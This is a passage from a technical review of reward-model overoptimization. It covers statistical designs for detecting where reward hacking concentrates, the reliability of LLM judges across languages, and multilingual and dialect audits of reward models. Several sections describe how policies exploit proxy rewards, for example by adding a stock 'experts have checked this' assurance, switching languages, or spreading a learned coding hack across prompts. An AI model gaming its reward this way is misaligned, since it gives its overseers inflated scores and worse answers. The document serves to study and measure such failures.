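$$r_i(s) = a_i + \alpha_g\, s - \beta_g\, s^2$$

This is Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ formula with separate coefficients for each group. The term $a_i$ accounts for the prompt's starting level, so a group doesn't count as exploited just because its answers were bad to begin with. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 in both languages, but $\beta$ is 0.2 in English and 0.3 in Swahili. True quality then peaks at about $n = 1{,}400$ in English and $n = 43$ in Swahili. A team that chose $n = 1{,}400$ based on English results would lose a quarter of the gain available in Swahili.

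Fitting the same equation to the proxy reward shows whether it kept rising where the true reward stalled. A simpler version computes $E(x)$ for every prompt at one preset $n$ and compares the group averages, where $E(x)$ is the standardized gain in proxy reward minus the standardized gain in true reward. In both versions, the prompt is the unit of analysis, because results for the same prompt at different values of $n$ are not independent observations.

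Researchers can estimate the early part of the curve before they optimize anything. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, approximated the gain in human-rated quality as $A s + B s^2$, where $A$ measures how closely the proxy tracks human ratings and $B$ measures whether the gain starts to level off. They estimated both from 30% of a set of rated items and predicted the gain on the rest better than simpler baselines did. Coefficients from one slice of data were useful on another, but recalibration improved the predictions, as one would expect if groups differ. They tested the method only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, and best-of-2 sampling reaches 0.19, so the method can't show which group collapses first under heavy optimization.

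The kind of optimization pressure matters as well as the amount. Wahi argues that some mechanisms of exploitation carry over readily between best-of-$n$, weight training and prompt optimization, while others need different conditions. A best-of-$n$ result is therefore a reason to expect the same pattern in training, but a training run is still needed to check it.

### What equal risk looks like

Suppose every answer has the same 2% chance of being an exploitation event, and a researcher samples 20 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. About 400 events will occur. By the binomial distribution, about 668 prompts will have none, 272 will have one and 60 will have two or more. Those 60 prompts make up 6% of the set and account for 32% of the events. This is a concentration ratio of 5.3, even though no prompt is riskier than any other.

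Any count of events per prompt, including Abahana's, needs this comparison. If every prompt has equal risk, the variance of the counts should be $20 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.39$. A variance well above that is evidence that risk differs between prompts. When events are rare, the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same results and is easier to use for whole groups. Under equal risk, a group of 50 prompts chosen in advance should have about 20 of the 400 events, and 95% of the time it will have between 12 and 29. A concentration ratio of 1.4 in a group that size means 28 events, which is consistent with equal risk.

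A hierarchical model handles prompts and groups together. If $p_i$ is the chance of an event on prompt $i$, then

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \mu + u_{g(i)} + v_i$$

where $u$ varies between groups and $v$ between prompts within a group, and the model estimates how large each kind of variation is. Exploitation may turn out to be very uneven across prompts while the groups hardly differ. It would then be concentrated, but in no group that anyone had thought to name.

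Such models also pull extreme rates toward the average. A prompt with three events in 20 answers has an observed rate of 15%. If the average risk estimated from the rest of the data is 2%, and the model gives that average the same weight as 50 answers, the estimate for the prompt falls to $(1+3)/(50+20)$, or 5.7%.

### Prompts chosen for their high scores

Looking for exploitation where the proxy reward is highest can mislead, because those prompts would show a gap between proxy and true reward even with an untrained policy. If the two rewards have a correlation of 0.6 across prompts, the 5% of prompts with the highest proxy rewards average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy but only 1.24 on the true reward. This gap of 0.82 looks like exploitation, but it arises because extreme scores are usually partly due to error. Prompt offsets make this worse, because a search for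 high raw scores also picks out prompts whose answers all score high for no reason.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) shows the same effect. The study used 24 tasks to choose the best instructions for an AI research agent, then tested those instructions on 500 other tasks. The agent's score on the new tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the original 24. The paper attributes the difference to selecting instructions on a small sample with a noisy judge.

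A test for concentrated exploitation should use one set of sampled answers to choose prompts and another to measure exploitation. If the selection uses scores from the trained policy, the researcher should apply the same selection rule to the starting policy and subtract any gap that appears there.

### How many prompts a study needs

To tell an exploitation rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$, the number of prompts needed in each group is approximately

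$$m = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})^2\; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. Telling 5% from 10% then takes about 430 prompts per group. The requirement grows quickly as the difference shrinks:

| Rates to tell apart | Prompts per group, one comparison | Prompts per group, 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
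| 5% and 15% | 140 | 260 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 820 |
| 5% and 7% | 2,200 | 4,200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 4,400 |

The right-hand column applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Without it, 20 independent comparisons between groups with equal risk have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A study can limit the loss of statistical power from the correction by first running a single test of whether any groups differ.

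Few studies of overoptimization use nearly this many prompts. Splitting the 128 test prompts in Aouad and colleagues' experiment into two equal groups would give a 19% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 10%. Rare groups need to be oversampled, because a random sample would have to include 8,600 prompts to contain 430 from a group that makes up 5% of them.

All of these figures assume that prompts are independent, which is plausible for best-of-$n$ but wrong for training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) followed individual prompts through 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems in *SimHack*. In their fitted model, reinforcing a hack on one prompt can raise the chance of hacking on others. Repeat runs also differed a good deal. When they used five runs of a training recipe to predict the typical step at which hacking took over in five more runs of it, the prediction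 was off by 24% on average.

If in one run the model learns a trick that works on tax questions, its answers to all the tax questions get worse together. Even with a correlation of 0.01 between outcomes in the same group and run, 430 prompts give only about as much information as 81 independent ones. A training study therefore needs several runs with different random seeds, and its error bars should be based on the variation between runs.

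Groups that researchers find by searching the data need to be confirmed on new data. Suppose researchers sort 1,000 prompts into 50 clusters of 20, and the true exploitation rate is 5% everywhere. There is still a 55% chance that at least one cluster will show a rate of 20% or more. Slice discovery methods run this risk because they search for groups where a model does badly. To confirm a group, researchers have to turn it into a rule that can classify new prompts, freeze the rule, and test it on held-out prompts with freshly sampled answers. If the claim is about training in general, the test should also use a new training run.

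### When the judge is the weak part

Everything so far assumes that the true reward is known. In most studies it comes from an LLM judge, which may be less accurate in some languages or on some topics. Psychologists check a test against a standard they call the criterion, and a flawed criterion can make groups appear to differ when they don't.

In a hypothetical test, exploitation occurs on 5% of prompts in both English and Swahili, and the judge catches 90% of it in both. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of the remaining English prompts and 6% of the remaining Swahili ones, the measured rates are 5.5% and 10.2%. A test with 430 prompts per group can detect almost exactly this difference, and adding more prompts would make the false result more statistically significant.

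A noisy judge can cause this problem even if it is unbiased. Suppose optimization raises the proxy reward by 1.0 standard deviation and true quality by 0.8 in both languages, so that $E$ is 0.2 in both. If the judge's scores correlate with true quality at 0.9 in English and 0.5 in Swahili, the measured gains in quality are 0.72 and 0.40, so the measured $E$ is 0.28 in English and 0.60 in Swahili.

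The judge's errors can also hide real exploitation. If the reward model and the judge both overrate confident Swahili answers, the judge will score the policy's answers higher as they become more confident, and the test will count this as an improvement.

There is good reason to expect judges to be less reliable in some languages than in others. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites earlier work by Fu and Liu on five judges in 25 languages. Average agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was lower in languages with little training data. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), an LLM judge annotated passages in AI-generated stories in five African languages. On the Hausa stories, its repeated runs matched each other with an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1, but its exact matches with the human annotations gave an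 F1 of only 0.08, or 0.20 when partial overlaps were counted. The human annotators also agreed with each other less than the judge agreed with itself, so part of the gap reflects a hard task, but the judge's consistency still did not show that it was accurate.

Published reliability figures often hide such differences. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviewed how studies had validated their judges and found several that did not report results separately for each language. One study reported a correlation of 0.948 with expert grades, pooled over two languages. A pooled correlation can be high just because answers in one language are better on average and the judge scores them higher.

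The problem also affects the matching step. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) did not run a classical DIF analysis on multilingual benchmarks, because that analysis requires groups matched on ability, and language itself affects how well models perform.

### Psychometric studies of LLM judges

By 2025 researchers were examining LLM judges with the statistical models that testing specialists use for human examiners, and more studies followed in 2026. Item response theory treats each rating as the result of a hidden quality and the properties of the question or rater. Rasch models are a simple version in which these influences are added together.

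The study closest to the needs of an exploitation test is by Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*. They had nine LLMs rate social media comments for hatefulness on a ten-question survey that thousands of people had already used. Their model for the odds of choosing a response one step more hateful was

$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k - \beta_{jm}$$

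Here $\theta_n$ is the hatefulness of the comment and $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the survey question, both fixed at the values estimated from human ratings. $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity, $\tau_k$ is the threshold for response $k$, and $\beta_{jm}$ is the extra severity of rater $j$ on comments about identity group $m$. A nonzero $\beta_{jm}$ is called differential rater functioning, the equivalent of DIF for a rater.

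Of the 126 combinations of model and identity group, 82 had a significant effect, compared with about 13 expected by chance even at the 10% level. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the human scale predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. This is strong evidence that a judge's strictness can depend on the subject of a text. However, it comes from mostly English comments written by people, and the effects are measured relative to human raters, who may have biases of their own.

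Judges can also change during a study. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered study, collected 110,571 responses from LLMs grading essays in two languages. All five version changes it examined shifted the judge's severity by more than chance, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A team that let its judge update between checkpoints could mistake a stricter judge for a worse policy.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges with small changes to the judging prompt, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms. To pass, a judge had to be consistent across these versions, and at least 70% of the variance in its quality estimates had to reflect real differences. No judge passed on every criterion. When judges rated whether a dialogue response was understandable, only 34% to 53% of the variance reflected real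 differences. They did not test for DIF between groups of prompts, but the results show that a judge's reliability can depend on which quality it rates. These differences in reliability would affect a comparison of topics that depend on different qualities.

Good average agreement also reveals little about which cases a judge finds hard. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by people and by 17 LLMs. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.37. They then estimated how hard each case was to judge by measuring how far individual ratings strayed from the Rasch model's predictions, and these estimates correlated at only 0.15. The LLMs had particular trouble judging consistency, or whether a summary is faithful to its source, where 75% of cases counted as hard for them and 51% for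 people. With only expert raters and larger LLMs, agreement on quality rose to 0.69, but agreement on difficulty was about 0.09. A judge that agrees better with people on quality may therefore still fail on cases that people find easy, and those cases may cluster in one group.

### Remedies and their costs

The cleanest remedy is a task with a checkable answer. *Countdown-Code* (2026) keeps its true reward out of training and uses it only to detect divergence from the proxy. To compare languages, researchers could translate the same mathematics problems into each one and check the final answers in the same way, which removes the judge and leaves translation quality as the main worry. But a checkable task leaves out tone, tact and local knowledge, where a reward model's group biases seem most likely. It may also produce no exploitation to study, since only two of the eight off-the-shelf models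 in *Countdown-Code* learned to exploit the proxy.

For everything else, the best criterion is people who belong to the group or speak its language, and who don't know which answers came from the optimized policy. They are expensive, so a sensible study would combine them with a judge. For group $g$, the corrected estimate of average quality is

$$\hat T_g = \bar J_g + \big(\bar H_g - \bar J_g^{\,\text{sub}}\big)$$

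where $\bar J_g$ is the judge's average over all answers, and $\bar H_g$ and $\bar J_g^{\,\text{sub}}$ are the human and judge averages over a random subsample. The correction removes the judge's average bias relative to the human raters, whatever its size. It has to be done separately for each group and each level of pressure, because the judge may be fine on ordinary answers and easily fooled by optimized ones. People can also have different standards in different groups, so some bilingual raters should grade answers in both languages.

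Adding more judges still leaves many errors. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, found that a panel's majority vote was wrong on 19% to 37% of items across five benchmarks. They warn that LLMs with similar training can agree for the same wrong reason. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found substantial disagreement between judges across languages, and casts doubt on the validity of LLM juries in multilingual work. It also notes that raw agreement looks high when nearly every answer gets the same label, such as "safe".

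Panels are more useful for finding doubtful cases. Ba and colleagues built a risk score from the judges' uncertainty, their disagreement and their sensitivity to small changes in the judging conditions. On questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the panel was wrong 23% of the time overall and 6% of the time on the half of the questions with the lowest risk scores. The doubtful cases should go to human raters. Discarding them would remove more prompts from the languages where judges are weak, which would distort the comparison between groups.

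Researchers can test the judge directly with anchor items, which are answers whose quality they already know. They might insert the same factual error into good English and Swahili answers and see how far the judge's score drops. A drop of 2 points in English and 0.8 in Swahili would reveal that the judge penalizes the error less in Swahili, before this weakness distorted the results. The anchors must be equivalent across groups, which researchers can either assume in advance or try to establish from the data. The anchors should also include the styles that optimization tends to produce.

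When a score has only one item and therefore no anchors, *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) offers a test that needs only the responses and the group labels. The test can't distinguish a noisier score from one that responds less to quality. This matters little for best-of-$n$, since both weaken selection in the same way, but the paper advises against the method whenever a score with several items is available.

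### Whether anyone has run the full test

No published study appears to combine preset prompt groups, rising optimization pressure, a criterion checked in each group and a test of the interaction, though a short search of arXiv can't rule one out. Several studies have most of these parts. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) plots best-of-$n$ results separately for two mathematics benchmarks and one of general reasoning. This is a step toward the design, but the benchmarks differ in difficulty and format as well as subject. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) computes both rewards for each question, and its prompts fall into two clear groups, those with a hint that earns reward for a wrong answer and those without. The experimenters planted that weakness, so the study can't show where exploitation concentrates naturally.

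*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) trained a translation model on an automatic quality score. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%, because the score did not check which language a translation was in. The paper evaluated the repaired model unusually carefully, with a word-overlap metric, an LLM judge and human raters. But it gives the failure rate for all language pairs together, so it is unclear whether some languages failed sooner than others.

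Aouad and colleagues' experiment has the right structure for best-of-$n$, and its prompts span code, mathematics and other topics. Sorting the prompts by topic and fitting a separate curve to each topic would take little extra work. With 128 prompts, this analysis could detect only very large differences between topics, and someone would still have to check that the gold model is equally good on every topic.

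## Audits across languages and topics

The easiest way to look for uneven errors is to have the reward model score existing answers and compare its accuracy across groups. Researchers have run such audits in dozens of languages and on a handful of topics. Nearly all of them find large differences in accuracy, but these differences may not show where exploitation will occur.

### Accuracy in 23 languages

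Until 2024 most tests of reward models were in English. The standard one was RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated these items into 23 other languages with Google Translate. Human checkers then removed prompts with several translation errors or concepts that exist only in English, which left 2,869 items per language. The 25 models tested were trained reward models, LLM judges, and policies trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), whose likelihoods can serve as an implicit reward.

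Every model did worse in the other languages than in English. The average drop was 3 points for the LLM judges and more than 8 for the other two kinds of model. Among the ten best models, the drop was about 6 points each in ordinary chat, difficult chat and safety, but only about 2 in reasoning (code and mathematics).

On ordinary chat, the seven LLM judges in the top ten lost 1.7 points on average, while the other three models lost 17.1. URM, a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters, lost the most, at 20.8 points.

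Every language has the same items, so the comparison is matched as long as translation preserves which answer is better and by how much. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with the original labels on 80% to 87% of a sample before the clean-up and on 94% to 98% after it. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 86%. Wrong labels could therefore account for a gap of about 4 points, which is close to the average loss in several categories.

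Translation errors can't account for the largest gaps between languages. URM scored 79.8% in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew. GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.4% on the same Hebrew items, just below its average of 83.5%, so the Hebrew translations must have been good enough to show which answer was better.

Accuracy was generally higher in languages with more training data. Averaged over all the models, it ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. But Gureja and colleagues found that replacing a weaker translation system with Google Translate raised scores by 1 to 3 points. Machine translation tends to be worse in languages with little data, so translation quality may explain some of the difference that seems to come from the amount of training data.

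### Newer tests

The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, beat the original results on the same benchmark. The range of tests has also grown. *mR3* (2025), which trains multilingual reward models that reason before scoring, uses MM-Eval, a benchmark with 18 languages in its main part and 122 in an additional one. *Lost in Translation* (2026) translated a test for judges of images and text into 25 languages.

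A weakness of translated items is that they were not originally written in the target language. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used real conversations instead. They collected 16,038 votes in more than 121 languages from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. However, coverage is very uneven, and English accounts for 55% of the votes. Korean has 338 votes, which is enough to measure an accuracy near 70% to within about 5 points. The roughly 115 languages outside the six most common share 2,367 votes, or about 20 each.

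### Higher scores for rarer languages

Accuracy only records which of two answers scores higher, so it can miss differences in scores between languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) measured those differences by running four trained reward models and four LLM judges on the M-RewardBench items in 23 languages, including English. Answers in lower-resource languages received higher scores. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic answers scored highest, while English, French, Italian and Spanish answers scored near the bottom. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of the web was −0.81.

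Zhou and colleagues say that human professionals translated the items, but the benchmark's creators used Google Translate. This probably doesn't undermine the result, since translation errors would normally make answers worse and lower their scores.

The shift has large effects wherever a system compares scores with a fixed cutoff. On safety items, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. With the same cutoff for both languages, 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed. In one item, the question was why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse answer, which accepted the premise, scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a filter would have removed it in English and kept it in Ukrainian.

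Giving each language its own cutoff helps, but the system then has to recognize the language. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English text, and a standard language detector labelled 44% of the mixed texts as English. Applying the English cutoff to the mixed texts raised acceptance from 50% to 75%.

A constant bonus for Ukrainian is a prompt offset, which is harmless under best-of-$n$ as long as every candidate answer is in Ukrainian. Zhou and colleagues found that subtracting one constant per language closed 61% of the gap in acceptance rates on average, so much of the bias is harmless in this way. They also found that particular combinations of language and item accounted for 19% of the variance in the centred scores. Some of that variance may come from offsets that differ from prompt to prompt, but any part that changes the ranking of answers to the same prompt could mislead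 optimization.

Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy free to choose its language might learn to get more reward by switching languages. Their data can't confirm this, because they translated each prompt together with its answers. A reward model that gives a high score to a Hindi answer to a Hindi question may well score a Hindi answer to an English question low. To test the warning, researchers would need to keep the prompt fixed and translate only the answer.

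Some training methods do compare languages within a prompt. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) has a policy answer the same question in several languages and rewards each answer partly for its similarity to a reference. The similarity scores were not comparable across languages, so the method has to calibrate them before comparing the answers. Liu and colleagues' translation model drifted into the wrong language, which shows that policies do switch languages when nothing in the reward discourages it.

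### The reward gap in MPO

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, appear to link reward directly to harm in different languages. They translated 100 safety questions, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, from English into five other languages. For three language models, they then measured the attack success rate (the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful response) and the "reward gap" between the safe and unsafe answers.

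| Language | Llama 3.1: gap | Llama 3.1: attacks | Gemma 2: gap | Gemma 2: attacks | Qwen2.5: gap | Qwen2.5: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% | 2.32 | 0% | 1.87 | 13% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% | 0.69 | 9% | 1.81 | 9% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% | 0.44 | 14% | 0.69 | 21% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% | 0.76 | 4% | 0.78 | 20% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% | 0.42 | 24% | 0.14 | 69% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% | 0.41 | 26% | 0.20 | 98% |

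Where the gap is small, attacks tend to succeed. It would be easy to conclude that reward models are weak in Bengali and Swahili and that policies exploit the weakness. But no trained reward model played any part in these measurements. The gap is

$$\mathrm{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

where $y_w$ is the safe answer, $y_l$ the unsafe one, $|y|$ the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) and $\pi$ the language model under test. The "reward" of an answer is just how likely the model is to write it, averaged over tokens. Llama's gap of 1.58 in English means that a typical token of the safe answer is 4.9 times as likely as a typical token of the unsafe one. In Bengali the ratio is 1.04.

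Both columns for each model therefore measure the same policy. One shows how strongly it leans toward safe text and the other shows how often it produces unsafe text, so we would expect them to be related. The table is good evidence that safety training carried over poorly to Bengali and Swahili, but it is not evidence of exploitation, because it doesn't show a proxy reward rising while quality fell.

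The gap is hard to compare across languages, even as a measure of the policy. Zhou and colleagues point out that tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, produce more tokens for unfamiliar languages. If the same answers take three times as many tokens in Bengali, the same total difference in log-likelihood produces a gap one-third the size.

The gap is still useful for training. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama to bring its gap in other languages closer to its gap in English, and the average attack success rate on a multilingual test fell from 32% to 6%.

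### Accuracy by topic

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative audit across topics. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users and not previously released. In five of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

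| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 78.5 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 91.8 | 97.6 | 76.5 |

A single reward model's accuracy can vary widely across types of prompt. QRM-Gemma gets 96% of the safety items right but only 37% of the items on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

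Much of that variation comes from how the test was built. In the Focus domain, the wrong answers respond to a slightly different question, which makes them easy to spot. In the instructions domain, all four answers come from the same language model and differ mainly in whether they obey one constraint. These domains are not matched on difficulty, as translated items are, so a low score in one doesn't show that the reward model is biased against it.

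Comparing two models on the same items avoids this problem. Gemini leads Skywork by 12 points in mathematics and trails it by 18 in Focus. If the domains differed only in difficulty, the better model would tend to lead in both. So the models have different strengths, partly because of their training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model on two collections of preferences. Accuracy was 74% in factuality and 71% in Focus with one collection, and 63% and 94% with the other.

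### Does accuracy in a domain predict what optimization does there?

Under best-of-$n$ sampling, reward model exploitation is partly concentrated in particular groups of prompts. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven established tests. Reward models with higher benchmark scores tended to choose better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. Accuracy in the benchmark's mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

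A reward model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well it works in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. One reward model scored 72.9 on the benchmark and was among the best at best-of-16, but PPO with it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Another scored 49.8 and was poor at best-of-16, yet raised the policy to 60.2. Only the second reward model came from the same model family as the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that a benchmark's answers may differ substantially from the policy's own.

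*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* also examined the question by prompt category. The experiment used ten reward models, trained with different proportions of the preference labels flipped, and each served in turn as the true reward for the other nine. It measured each policy's improvement as a share of the improvement from optimizing the true reward directly. Under best-of-$n$, a reward model's accuracy on mathematics predicted results on mathematics with a rank correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other categories. Under PPO, accuracy on mathematics was the worst of the five predictors of those results, at 0.15. A category's own accuracy was the best predictor, or tied for best, in three of five categories under best-of-$n$ and in two of five under PPO. The paper suggests that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO.

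All these correlations compare different reward models within one domain, so they can help a developer choose a reward model for mathematics, for example. Testing whether exploitation is concentrated requires comparing different domains within one reward model, which these correlations don't do. QRM-Gemma's 37% on precise instructions may be a reason to prefer another reward model for that work, but it doesn't show that a policy trained against QRM-Gemma would deteriorate more on precise instructions than on safety.

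### Same accuracy, different exploitability

Low accuracy does not necessarily imply exploitation, because accuracy counts errors regardless of their cause. Suppose half of a policy's answers to each prompt are good and half are bad. A reward model scores every good answer 1, four in five bad answers 0, and the remaining bad answers 2. Given a good answer and a bad one, it scores the good one higher 80% of the time.

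Two reward models could both fit this description but differ in what their overrated answers have in common. One might overrate answers because of chance details of wording that don't recur from one prompt to the next, while the answers the other overrates all end with the same assurance that experts have checked them.

| | Accidental errors | Errors that favor the assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 80% | 80% |
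| Good answers at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Good answers under best-of-3 | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Good answers under best-of-16 | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Good answers after long training | Near 100% | Near 0% |

Best-of-$n$ gives identical results with both because it only chooses among answers that the policy already writes. With 16 answers, there is an 81.5% chance that at least one is overrated, and best-of-$n$ then always selects an overrated answer. Accidental errors can therefore do serious harm under best-of-$n$ when they are large and fall only on bad answers.

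When the reward model's errors are accidental, bad answers score 0.4 on average and good ones score 1, so the policy does best by writing good answers, although a policy that saw the same few prompts many times might still memorize particular overrated answers. The second reward model always gives 2 to a bad answer that ends with the assurance. Once the policy learns to add the assurance, its score doubles and it stops writing good answers.

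Exploitation can even be worse in the group where the reward model is more accurate. Suppose that the reward model overrates 30% of bad answers in Swahili by accident, and in English overrates only the 5% that contain the assurance. Its accuracy is then 70% in Swahili and 95% in English. Bad Swahili answers still get a lower average reward (0.6) than good ones, so training improves the policy's Swahili. In English, the assurance appears in 2.5% of answers before training. A training method that samples 16 answers per prompt will find it on one prompt in three, and can then make it more common. A developer who used the audit to decide where to look for exploitation would choose Swahili, although exploitation is more likely in English.

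### Signs of a reproducible error

Auditors can sometimes distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Random errors can't push accuracy below 50%, so a score clearly under that means some feature of the answers is causing the reward model to score the worse one higher.

Frick and colleagues found similar scores in coding. Besides the votes, they built a test from five benchmarks with checkable answers, sampling 32 answers to each question from the same language model. A baseline that always prefers the longer answer was right on only 31% of the coding pairs, so the longer program was usually the wrong one. The reward model internLM2-7B-Reward scored 73% on mathematics and 44% on coding, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored 65% and 49%. The best coding score, 74%, came from a reward model trained on data designed to remove biases such as a preference for longer answers. Such a preference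 would explain the pattern, although Frick and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

They also plotted the percentage of correct choices as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32, and many of the reward models overoptimized on the coding benchmark. Code tests determined which answers were correct, so a biased judge can't explain the result. Of these audits' results, this comes closest to showing exploitation in a particular topic, but it covers only mild optimization. The reward models also differed widely, so the weakness belongs to certain reward models on coding prompts, not to coding in general.

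Choosing better test answers can make accuracy more informative. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization in 14 reward models on mathematics problems, using best-of-$n$ with up to 1,024 answers. They defined it as the area between the proxy and true reward curves divided by the area under the true curve, then checked how well 16 test designs predicted it.

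For mathematics, RewardBench pairs a human solution as the correct answer with GPT-4 output as the wrong one. This design explained at most 3% of the variation between reward models. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens, about half the length of a language model's step-by-step solutions, so a reward model could often tell the two apart by style alone.

Tests that set style against substance are meant to prevent this. RM-Bench, for example, presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, designs of this type explained between 7% and 41% of the variation, depending on the policy and the scoring rule. Such designs test only one mistake per prompt, because they rewrite the same wrong answer in each style. The best design compared three correct answers with three wrong ones, all from randomly chosen language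 models, and explained 84% to 94% of the variation.

Lower reward model accuracy goes with more overoptimization when the wrong answers in the accuracy test are varied enough to include the mistakes that optimization will produce. Kim and colleagues showed this by comparing reward models on a single topic. Using their method to compare topics would require a reliable measure of true reward in chat and safety, where there is no final answer to check.

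## Audits across dialects and user groups

A reward model can also work poorly for particular groups of users, because people write in different dialects and want different things from an answer. Researchers can study dialects much as they study languages, by converting prompts and answers from one dialect to another and checking whether the model's accuracy changes. Differences in what people want are harder to study because the true reward of an answer then depends on who is reading it.

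### Accuracy in African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. It has its own grammar and pronunciation. For example, speakers may leave out "is" where mainstream English requires it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on RewardBench items before and after converting the items to this dialect. They removed items that contained code, which left 1,843, and converted the prompts and answers with one set of rules that changes grammar and another that changes spelling to reflect pronunciation. In earlier validation work, speakers of the dialect had accepted each grammar rule they checked at least 91% of the time. Reviewers who spoke the dialect had rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

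All 17 reward models were less accurate on the converted items. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 points and averaged 4, and it was statistically significant for 12 models. The average drop was about half that of trained reward models on the non-English portions of the translated RewardBench.

Both answers in each pair follow the same prompt, so prompt offsets can't explain the drop. Wrong labels probably can't explain all of it either. The reward models ranked 78% of the original pairs correctly on average, so conversion would have to change which answer is better in about 7% of pairs to lower accuracy by 4 points. That seems like a lot for rules that preserve meaning so well. But the unnatural wording could have made the answers harder to score.

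Some of the changed rankings involve safety. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN as "1234". The ranking reversed when the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?". Mire and colleagues chose such cases as illustrations and did not report whether safety items were affected more than others.

### Converted text and human-written text

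Mire and colleagues also tested whether text in African American Language gets lower scores than the same text in mainstream English. They used the converted items and a second collection, mostly tweets, that people had rewritten from African American Language into mainstream English. The two collections gave very different results. Effect sizes here are in standard deviations, and positive values mean that mainstream English scored higher.

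| | Converted items | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,843 | 2,365 |
| Original version | Mainstream English | African American Language |
| Prompt | Yes | None (left empty) |
| Effect sizes | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Reward models scoring mainstream English higher | 17 | 6 |
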